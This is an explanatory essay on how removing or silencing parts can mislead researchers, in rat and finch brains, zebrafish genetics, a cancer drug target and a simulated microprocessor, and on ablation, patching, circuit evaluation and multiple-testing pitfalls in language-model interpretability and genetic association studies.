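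According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the team found the discrepancy by chance. Bence Ölveczky, who led the study, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy that part completely. Ten days later, the rat pressed the lever correctly without any practice in between, so relearning cannot explain the recovery. The rats also kept their individual paw movements.

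The team then moved to zebra finches, because biologists know their song circuit in detail. A brain area called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which sets the timing of the song. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. In five others, the team silenced Nif with the drug muscimol, and within about 20 minutes the birds produced something like the babbling of young finches. The same dose given slightly above Nif, nearer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC did not cause the babbling.

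The team found what had gone wrong by recording from HVC in four birds while destroying most of Nif on one side. Activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over the following hours, and the song returned to its old form by the second day. Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's cells adjusted their own sensitivity to make up for the lost input. They call an area "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity but no information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information the behaviour needs.

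But permanent damage is not always the better guide. *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, describes two areas in the monkey brain that can each trigger rapid eye movements. An animal that loses either area has trouble making them only for a while, but the trouble lasts if it loses both. A physiologist who destroyed one area and tested the animal only after it recovered would wrongly conclude that the area had no part in eye movements. So a quick test can overstate a part's importance, and a slow test can understate it.

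### Knockdowns and mutants

Geneticists faced the same choice with zebrafish. From the early 2000s they studied genes with morpholinos, short synthetic molecules that keep the embryo from using a chosen gene's RNA copies to make protein. They call this a knockdown because the gene stays intact. Gene-editing tools later made it easy to breed mutants in which the gene does not work at all, and the two methods often gave different results.

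Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, made mutants for more than 20 genes and found that few of the mutations harmed embryos. For ten of the genes, the mutants lacked the defects previously reported after morpholino knockdowns. According to *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype*, about 80% of the knockdown effects in the 2015 study did not appear in mutants. Many biologists took this to mean that morpholinos often harm embryos by acting on something other than their target.

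A second discovery that year, by Andrea Rossi and colleagues, complicated this conclusion. They studied *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels. Knockdown embryos had badly malformed vessels, while the mutants looked healthy. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure* recounts that the mutants, unlike the knockdown embryos, had increased the activity of related genes called Emilins. The breakdown of a mutant's faulty RNA can trigger this response. A mutant fish may therefore look healthy because other genes are compensating for one it would normally use.

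Rossi and colleagues also found that the *egfl7* mutants resisted the knockdown, which *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* explains as further evidence against a simple side effect. If the morpholino had damaged blood vessels by acting on some other target, it should have damaged the mutants' vessels too.

By 2017, Stainier, Raz and colleagues, in *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish*, could list four reasons why a knockdown might look worse than a mutant:

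- The mother's egg contains normal RNA from the gene. This can carry a mutant embryo through early development, but a morpholino can block it.
- The morpholino affects something besides its target.
- The mutation leaves the gene partly working.
- The mutant compensates, and the knockdown embryo does not.

They recommend injecting the morpholino into mutants without a working copy of the gene. Any extra defect must then be a side effect, because the morpholino has no working gene to block. If the morpholino causes a defect in normal embryos but not in the mutants, compensation is the likely reason. The 80% figure therefore measures how often the two methods disagreed, not how often the knockdowns were wrong.

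### The cancer drug that did not need its target

Knockdowns gave the wrong result for MELK, a human protein unusually abundant in many tumours. Several laboratories had reduced MELK with RNA interference, another way of blocking a gene's RNA, and reported that cancer cells stopped multiplying. Chemists developed a drug, OTS167, to inhibit the protein, and doctors began testing it on patients.

In 2017 Ann Lin, Christopher Giuliano and colleagues in Jason Sheltzer's laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the MELK gene itself in cells from breast cancer and six other types of cancer. The cells kept dividing at the normal rate. When the researchers gave OTS167 to cells that had no MELK, it still stopped them from dividing, so it had to be acting on something else.

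The second experiment matters more than the first because the healthy mutants could have been compensating, as the *egfl7* fish were, but a drug cannot work by blocking a protein that is absent. The earlier evidence had looked strong because RNA interference and the drug gave the same result, yet both can affect molecules other than their target. The finding shows that OTS167's developers were wrong about how it kills cells, though the drug may still be useful against cancer.

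### The Donkey Kong transistor

Researchers usually have to argue about what a part of a brain or cell does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying something that engineers already understood. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari games console. The simulation reproduced the state of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, which are tiny switches.

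In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game.

| Effect of removing the transistor | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
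| One or two games fail | 385 | 11% |

Some of the 385 transistors stopped only one game when removed. The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and one game may need an operation that another does not use while starting up. None of them is dedicated to a single game such as Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist who found a brain cell with such a specific effect might well name it after the behaviour. Jonas and Kording call the apparent finding of game-specific transistors "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would carry over to other games.

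The experimenters had perfect tools and complete data, but they would still have gone wrong if they had inferred a transistor's function from which game failed without it. Neither damage spreading to other parts nor compensation in the usual sense can explain this mistake, because the simulation removed exactly one transistor each time and the chip cannot rewire itself.

Other methods gave results that were similarly easy to over-interpret. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording picked out had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions of the chip found some real connections but missed others, including an obvious one from the accumulator, which holds results, to the registers. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few patterns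 did recover the chip's clock signal, which Jonas and Kording could recognise because they already knew that the chip had a clock.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is unlike a brain in many ways. Brains are noisier, have many kinds of cell, and can adapt to damage. Most of these differences should make the chip easier to study, so they do little to excuse the methods. A better objection is that starting a video game combines many operations and leaves others untested, which makes it a poor task for finding out what one transistor does. Jonas and Kording concede that removals would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, but add that neuroscientists rarely have such a clean task either. John Krakauer and colleagues made the related argument in 2017 that neuroscientists need to analyse a behaviour carefully before they interfere with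 the circuits behind it.

Jonas and Kording also applied each method fairly mechanically, whereas a good laboratory would use one result to design the next experiment. Their study is strong evidence against naming a part after the task that fails without it, but it is therefore weaker evidence about what a patient investigator could learn from removing parts. They suggest that someone who already suspected the chip contained an adder might be able to find it.

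### Networks that compensate

A neural network can also make up for a missing part within a single run, without further training. Wang and colleagues saw this in 2022, when backup heads took over from the ablated name movers in GPT-2 small. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect. It occurred even though the developers had not used dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so might teach a model to cope without them.

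Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda followed in 2024 with a broader study of single attention heads, using ordinary text and models of several families and sizes. They found that self-repair was common but incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes more than made up for the removed head. Hu and colleagues compare this with the finches, because in both cases the result of removing a part depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on the part itself.

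Rushing and Nanda traced some of the repair to the rescaling that many language models apply to the residual stream before computing an answer from it. Suppose the stream is the list (3, 4), the first number is the right answer's score before rescaling, and the model divides the list by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The rescaled score is 3/5 = 0.6. One head contributed (1, 1) to the list. If the model still divided by 5 after this head was removed, the score would fall to 2/5 = 0.4. But the new list, (2, 3), has a length of only about 3.6, so the score falls to about 0.55. The rescaling hides roughly three-quarters of the head's contribution, although no other head has compensated for its removal.

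A small effect after ablation is weak evidence that a component does little. Researchers can better estimate how much it does by measuring what it adds to the model's answer during a normal run and comparing that with the effect of removing it.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Activation patching can fail in the opposite way, by making a direction look important when the model does not use it. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed this for subspace patching, in which researchers replace the activation along one direction and leave the rest unchanged.

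A network of three neurons, much like their simplest example, shows the problem. Neuron A copies the input, but nothing later in the network uses it. Neuron B always gives 0, although the output would count it double if it were active. Neuron C copies the input and passes it to the output. The output is therefore 2B + C. An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

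Now a researcher patches the direction that combines A and B equally. The sum A + B is 1 for the first input and 5 for the second, so the patch adds 2 to each neuron. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes exactly as it would if this direction carried the input. But normally all the information goes through C. The patch worked by using the signal in A, which has no effect on the output, to activate B, which is normally inactive.

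Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, both in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They also proposed that it explains Hase and colleagues' finding that edits can succeed in layers where tracing shows little.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can satisfy it. They also attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The three-neuron example, whose sums anyone can check, still shows that a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use what was patched. Researchers still dispute how often such patches occur with carefully chosen directions. A researcher can at least check whether the patch gives any component an activation it never has on real inputs, as happened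 to B.

### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the circuit still does the task. In September 2026, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* examined what such tests leave out. It divided the prompts into those the full model gets right and those it gets wrong, then measured how often each circuit gives the same answer as the model, including the same wrong answer.

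On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name for only 884 of 100,000 prompts. The study tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and three that automatic methods had found, replacing everything outside each circuit with its average activation:

| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
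| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The model is so rarely wrong that the problem doesn't show up in an overall score. The 26-head circuit agrees with the model on about 98.7% of all prompts, but a rule that always gave the right name would agree on 99.1% without explaining anything about how the model works.

The rarity of errors does not fully explain the gap. The study also tested Google's Gemma-2 on hard science questions, where 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. A circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of the difference arises because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where any disturbance can change the answer. When the study compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several gaps on the science questions shrank,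 but those on the indirect-object task remained. There were also exceptions, such as a circuit for completing Python documentation that matched slightly more of the model's errors than of its right answers.

The study then tried to recover the missing errors by putting attention heads back into Wang and colleagues' circuit. A search chose 63 of 3,574 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to 41.3% at best. Biasing the circuit towards the wrong name raised it to 20.4%, so the added heads did more than make the circuit more prone to error. The 26 heads are thus a fair account of how the model succeeds, but the model's choice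 also depends on heads that the circuit leaves out.

### When removal changes the parts that remain

Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the signals that reach the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion. In October they reported that it can lead researchers to choose the worse of two circuits. A similar problem arose in HVC when it suddenly lost its input from Nif.

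They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. For each pair, they checked which circuit had the better faithfulness score, based on how closely its probabilities matched the full model's, and which better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. For one task, comparing years, they counted valid answers instead of matches with the model's answers. A pair was misranked if the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

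The team first made circuits by swapping parts in and out of known ones, so that no search method could cause the errors. On the task of comparing years, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of circuits when the team replaced outside signals with signals from other prompts. It misranked 53.4% when they used zeros instead, and in those cases the better-scoring circuit was actually worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. The team also tested circuits that four automatic methods had found in ordinary language models. The score misranked 13.2–24.4% of those pairs when they used signals from other prompts.

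The problem is smaller than these last figures suggest, because the circuits that the score wrongly preferred were worse by only about one or two points on average. On a test with 100 prompts and three sets of replacement signals, one point is roughly three answers out of 300. A circuit can also match the model's probabilities slightly better and its final answers slightly worse without any distortion. The results with zeros are more serious because those losses were large.

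To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs in which the mistake persisted on new prompts. They searched for a set of outside signals that, when restored to their normal values, would make the score rank the better circuit higher. They found such a set for 96 of the pairs, and it also worked on the new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

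This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the mistakes. However, the team allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and a similar search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restoring signals can also make a right ranking wrong. Their standard for the better circuit is also limited because they had to replace outside signals to measure it, since nobody can run a circuit without surroundings.

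### Stronger designs

The simplest improvement is a rescue experiment, in which the researcher puts the removed part back and checks whether the ability returns. In a zebrafish knockdown, this means injecting RNA that makes the same protein but cannot be blocked by the morpholino. Stainier and colleagues also recommend injecting RNA for a non-working version of the protein, which should not rescue the embryo. The random heads in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* served a similar purpose by showing that adding arbitrary heads would not have recovered most of the errors.

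Rescue can still mislead, so it is risky to rely on it alone. In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, Law and Sargent (2014) overturned their own earlier work on the gene *pak4*. Their knockdowns had harmed embryos, and RNA had rescued them, but mutants without the gene grew into normal, fertile adults. They concluded that losing *pak4* had not caused the original defects. Compensation, which the *egfl7* study reported a year later, may explain some of the difference between the knockdowns and the mutants.

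A second safeguard is to remove the part in several ways that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. For MELK, CRISPR was a better check than more RNA interference because it acts on the gene rather than its RNA. *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes* (Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues, 2020) describes altering the short stretch of a gene where the morpholino binds while leaving the gene able to work. If the morpholino still harms these embryos, it must be acting elsewhere. In a network, researchers can replace a component's output with zeros, averages or signals from other prompts and compare the results. If the component matters only when they use zeros, the zeros may be causing the effect.

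When researchers suspect that one part is compensating for another, they can remove both together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make. When the experimenters briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover in time. Each half could evidently restore the other, which silencing only one half would not have revealed.

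A double dissociation compares two parts and two abilities. Broca's patients could barely speak, but he thought they understood. In the 1870s the German physician Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but understood poorly. Together, the two kinds of patient rule out an explanation that doctors might have accepted from Broca's patients alone, that speaking is harder than understanding and so any brain damage affects it first. Yona and colleagues' entity cells come close to the same pattern, because suppressing the neuron for one person damaged recall about that person and spared recall about others.

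A double dissociation does not reveal what either part does. For example, two transistors would form a perfect double dissociation if removing one stopped only Donkey Kong and removing the other stopped only Space Invaders.

To find a part's function, researchers need to predict more than the final loss. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component performs, then working out which quantities inside the system should change when the component is disturbed and which should stay the same. Otchy and colleagues did this with a computer model of HVC as a chain of cells, each setting off the next. The model predicted that without Nif the chain would run slowly and often stop early, then recover as the cells became more sensitive. The finches' songs did slow down and break off early, then recovered within days.

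*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* used the same approach to explain the recovered errors. It tested the hypothesis that the object in the sentence, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", was changing the signals that steer the model away from the repeated name. It replaced the information from the object with information from the word "snack", and the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of 137 cases. It then repeated the test while holding the steering signals fixed. If the object acted only through those signals, all 107 corrections should have disappeared. Only 68 did, so the object also affected the answer by some other route.

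## Many possible analyses and too few corrections

Researchers who try many analyses and report only the successes can find convincing patterns in noise. Many geneticists who studied depression in the 1990s and 2000s made this mistake. Each laboratory tested a few genes in a few hundred people, and positive results were more likely to be published. Brain-imaging researchers had a similar problem. Interpretability researchers have it now, because they can test thousands of components in a network, each in many ways.

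### The serotonin transporter gene

The serotonin transporter is a protein that returns the chemical messenger serotonin to the nerve cells that released it. Many antidepressants block this protein, so its gene was a natural candidate for a role in depression. The gene has a short and a long version, and cells make less of the protein from the short one. Early studies gave conflicting results on whether people with the short version had more depression.

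Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of life stress on depression*, proposed that the gene affects the risk of depression mainly in people under stress. They used a study that had followed about 1,000 people in Dunedin, New Zealand, since early childhood. For 847 participants, they recorded which versions of the gene each person had and how many stressful events, such as losing a job, the person had experienced between the ages of 21 and 26. Among people with four or more events, 33% of those with at least one short copy had become depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long copies. Scientific American reported that variation in one gene "more than doubles" a person's chances of depression in response to stress.

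The researchers took care to check whether stressful events were only a sign of other genes that raise the risk of depression. If they were, the combination of the transporter gene and the events should also have been linked to depression that came before the events, and it was not. The researchers also wrote that it was too early to discuss medical uses until others had repeated the result.

However, only 29 people had two long copies and four or more stressful events, so the 17% was about five people. Four more cases would have raised it to 31%. The main statistical test used the whole sample, but its results were also close to the threshold for significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there is no real effect, is below 0.05. For four measures of depression, the p-values for the combined effect of gene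 and stress ranged from 0.01 to 0.056.

By 2018 more than 8,000 publications had cited the study. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links with depression by 2013, and that few groups agreed. Five pooled analyses of the serotonin transporter gene all estimated a small direct effect, but the effect was significant in only three.

Failed replications did not end the debate, because defenders could say that the effect depended on a different kind of stress, another measure of depression or another variant in the same gene. Any of these explanations might have been true, but testing each one gave researchers another chance of a positive result. Someone who runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold has about a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, notes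 that studies of this kind tended to report large effects from modest samples and to leave many choices in the analysis open.

Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested these ideas in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They chose the 18 genes most often studied for depression and registered their plan before the analysis. As a group, these genes had no stronger link with depression than other genes. They also found no sign that stress or hardship brought out an effect of the best-known variants.

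One of the 16 variants passed the team's lenient threshold for a direct effect, on one measure of depression. But the team ran about 120 such tests, which would produce an average of 0.4 false positives by chance. One gene, DRD2, was linked with depression in one large dataset but not in the other.

Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely to find these effects. Border and colleagues tested this with a simulation that assigned half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports by coin toss. Even then, they would almost certainly have detected effects as large as those in the small studies. In the same data, childhood abuse raised the odds of depression by about 66%, so the measurements were good enough to reveal a known cause.

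### How a lenient threshold fills a literature with errors

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the genes that researchers test has an effect large enough for their studies to detect, and that the chance of detecting such an effect, called the power, is 80%. In 100,000 tests, 100 involve a gene with such an effect, and researchers detect 80 of them. The other 99,900 tests produce 4,995 false positives at the 0.05 threshold. Only 80 of the 5,075 positive findings, or 1.6%, are true.

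| Threshold | Power | True findings | False findings | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 6 | 4,995 | 0.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 80% | 80 | 0.005 | Over 99.99% |

The row with 6% power is closer to what happened. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of genes and environments, half of which had samples of 345 people or fewer. The strongest single variant in a recent genome-wide study multiplies the odds of depression by only 1.044. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 34,100 people even at the 0.05 threshold, and with 345 people the power is about 6%.

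Researchers who chose candidate genes for biological reasons would have said that the odds of a gene mattering were much better than 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 10 of their genes had mattered, 64% of positive findings from studies with 80% power would have been true. A lenient threshold can therefore be reasonable when researchers know enough to pick likely candidates. The comparison with other genes shows that depression researchers did not know enough to do this.

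The calculation also assumes that researchers publish every test. In the review that Border and colleagues cite, 96% of first reports of an effect were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. Replication attempts with null results had larger samples than those with significant results.

### Genome-wide thresholds and replication

Genome-wide association studies test variants across the whole genome instead of choosing genes in advance. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the common variants in people of European ancestry amount to roughly a million independent tests. Geneticists use the Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by a million to get a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. With this threshold, the chance of even one false positive in a whole study is about 5%.

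A study with a stricter threshold misses more real effects unless its sample is larger. The sample needed to detect a given effect is proportional to the square of the sum of two numbers, one set by the threshold and the other by the power. For 80% power, that square is (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.8 at the 0.05 threshold and (5.45 + 0.84)² ≈ 39.6 at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Researchers need about five times as many people at the stricter threshold, so the variant that took 34,100 people to detect now takes about 170,000. Few laboratories could recruit that many, and geneticists therefore formed consortia and pooled their data.

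The threshold protects against chance findings, but not against a fault in the whole dataset, such as a difference in ancestry between patients and healthy people. In 2007 a working group from two US health institutes published guidelines for replicating results in independent samples, which became a normal part of genome-wide studies. A new sample also gives a fairer estimate of an effect's size, because the first estimate had to be large to pass the threshold.

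Replication with a lenient threshold can leave most confirmed findings false. If researchers repeated all 5,075 positive findings from the example at the 0.05 threshold, they would confirm 64 true ones and about 250 false ones, so 20% of the confirmed findings would be true. A third round would raise that share to about 80%.

Border and colleagues also checked the 16 strongest variants from a genome-wide study in a separate sample. Three passed the same threshold they had used for the candidate genes, in line with the two to seven they expected given how small the effects were. The review *Major Depressive Disorder* quotes a panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health, which advised researchers to abandon candidate-gene studies of psychiatric and behavioural traits for "well-powered, unbiased association studies".

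### The dead salmon and the 70 teams

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The scan divides the brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels, and software tests each one for activity. With 8,000 voxels and a significance threshold of 0.001, about eight would seem active by chance. A standard analysis found active voxels in the salmon, but they disappeared when the team corrected for the number of tests.

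Edward Vul and colleagues criticised a different practice in the same year. Some researchers used circular reasoning by selecting the voxels whose activity correlated most strongly with a trait, such as a personality score, and then reporting how strong the correlation was in those same voxels. Suppose a researcher scans 16 people, compares 10,000 voxels with a personality score and keeps those with a p-value below 0.001. With so few people, only correlations of about 0.74 or stronger, positive or negative, will pass. If the data are pure noise, about ten voxels will still pass, and the researcher will report a very strong correlation.

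A correction for the number of tests would remove most of these false findings, but the remaining estimates would still tend to be too high, because a real but weak correlation would pass only when chance exaggerated it. Researchers can avoid this bias by selecting voxels with one half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other half. Interpretability researchers can do the same by choosing components on one set of prompts and testing them on another, as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* did with the attention heads it added to a circuit.

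Analysts can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported giving one brain-imaging dataset to 70 teams and asking each to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data exactly the same way, and they reached different conclusions about several hypotheses.

The teams' results were more alike than their conclusions. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, point out that brain images usually leave out results that miss the significance threshold. Two teams with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 have nearly the same evidence, but one reports activity and the other reports none. When researchers also displayed the weaker activity, the teams' results looked more consistent. Taylor and colleagues also warn that strict correction can hide real effects. They recommend highlighting the significant regions and showing the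 rest faintly.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., December 2025) defines a dead salmon as an explanation that researchers get from a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism. To produce one, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

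The team deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which would probably have removed the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because, as with the SAEs trained on random transformers, the activations still reflect the words in the text, and a word such as "wonderful" suggests a positive review. A probe on a trained network therefore needs to beat both chance and probes on random networks.

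Méloux and colleagues turned this into a significance test. They trained the same probe on the real network and on 100 random versions of it, then counted how many random versions scored at least as well as the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 101. Twenty random versions can be enough to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

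On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing, but none significantly beat the random versions, because at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as each trained layer. When the probe had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers significantly beat the random versions. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, because much of it is already present in the words that enter the network.

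The test can also give a positive result. In Pythia-160M, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variation before the names passed through any layers, and about 38% after they passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which is evidence that training improved the model's representation of location.

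### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues divide interpretability's statistical failures into four kinds:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for many tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
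- **Mismatch with the claim:** the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by treating a successful probe as proof that the network uses a property.

More data and proper corrections reduce estimation error, and random networks expose many mismatches. None of these can remove non-identifiability, as one of the team's examples shows. Suppose a network receives an input of 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher who ablates B finds that A alone always gives the right output, and ablating A gives the same result for B. Three circuits therefore fit perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together.

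Testing more inputs would not help, because all three circuits would pass every time. Preferring the smallest circuit would still leave a tie between the circuit with only A and the one with only B. The researcher has to set the components directly, one at a time. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both.

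In a large network, researchers may not know which intervention will separate the candidate explanations. This is a practical problem, because Hochman and colleagues found a second route to the same fact for most of their prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the candidates when researchers cannot separate them.

They also respond to several alternative views. Some researchers think better methods will solve these problems. The team answers that many improvements so far, such as random baselines, were statistical. Others believe each network runs one true algorithm, but they would still need evidence that singles it out. Preferring simpler explanations can narrow the options, but it could not settle the choice between A and B. Others propose treating explanations as descriptive statistics, but many interpretability claims are about what would happen if someone changed a component.

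The most practical alternative is to judge explanations by their usefulness, which may be enough for some purposes. Someone who only wants to predict the output could monitor A and ignore B. But someone who wants to stop the behaviour would fail by removing only A, because B would still produce it. Méloux and colleagues add that tests of usefulness also need baselines and estimates of uncertainty.

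Their approach is not meant for exploratory work, where researchers look for ideas to test, or for studies of what people understand from an explanation. It also doesn't stop researchers from choosing a question that suits their favourite explanation. It only requires them to state the choice so that readers can judge it.

### One model, thousands of analyses

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to file documentation about how high-risk AI systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account of one model, and measured how much a circuit depends on the analyst's choices.

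Mahale registered a plan to search for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small using every combination of options for seven choices, such as the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success. All the options came from published software. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A program then wrote a short statement of each circuit's size and main location (early, middle or late layers).

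The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a large circuit mainly in early layers, and the next (28.5%) described a small circuit mainly in late layers. When Mahale compared only analyses with the same measure of success, 59.4% of pairs still differed. Mahale then compared only circuits of equal size, and only by whether the statements placed them in early, middle or late layers. The statements differed in 27.1% of these pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore found some real structure, but two analysts could still easily disagree about where it was.

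The 73.2% figure probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree. A third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. An analyst should reject a circuit that cannot do the task. Still, circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections gave different statements in more than half of pairs. The study also weights every combination equally, whereas analysts may favour a few standard ones. It covers one model and one task, and Mahale has registered a second study on Pythia-160M.

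Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation, so such differences might be harmless. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits succeeded on the same prompts. The pairs agreed on about 60% of prompts, barely more than chance would produce given how often each circuit was right. These circuits were therefore not interchangeable, though the many tiny circuits that barely worked may explain part of the result.

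### A tie that looked like a discovery

Even the order of items in a list can create an apparent finding. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026), Sheng and Fu compared two versions of a language model they had trained to predict steps in simple logical proofs, one ordinary and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They ranked the attention heads in each version's circuits and compared the top ten.

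The overlap was 0.666 (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists combined), which is equivalent to sharing eight heads out of ten. An overlap this high seems to show that the two versions use the same mechanism, but most of it came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had tied scores, and the software took whichever came first in its list, so it tended to pick the same heads for both versions. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head out of ten. When they used another scoring method that produced no ties at the cut-off, the overlap was 0.006, close to chance.

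Other findings were more stable. Sheng and Fu prepared models in three ways before a final stage of training, then ranked the three groups by the size of their circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or changed how the circuit represented attention heads, but for one kind of circuit it changed when they allowed a different amount of error. Even when the ranking stayed the same, the searches may have found different components.

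An ablation gave stronger evidence about what some components do. In the version with most weights at zero, Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in those for the separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%.

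### Unstated assumptions

A causal claim about a network depends on assumptions as well as measurements. For example, a researcher who uses activation patching usually assumes that the patch does not work through a normally inactive pathway, though it did in Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron example. In May 2026, Lin and Liu checked whether ten interpretability papers stated such assumptions (*Position*, 2026). None had a section for them, six discussed them partly and four did not state them. Five of the papers used a good score on a test such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately explaining the assumptions behind that claim.

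This audit was small, Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person classified them. They then extended it to 30 papers, read by two people, and again found no section on assumptions. This result adds almost no evidence, because the two readers saw only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would not normally appear. The two readers also agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging how well each disclosed its assumptions.

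Lin and Liu want researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption were false. They acknowledge that such lists could become a formality. A claim without a list can still be correct. Lists would mainly help other researchers see what to test, and one for patching might have helped them find the problem of inactive pathways earlier.

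### Running the code

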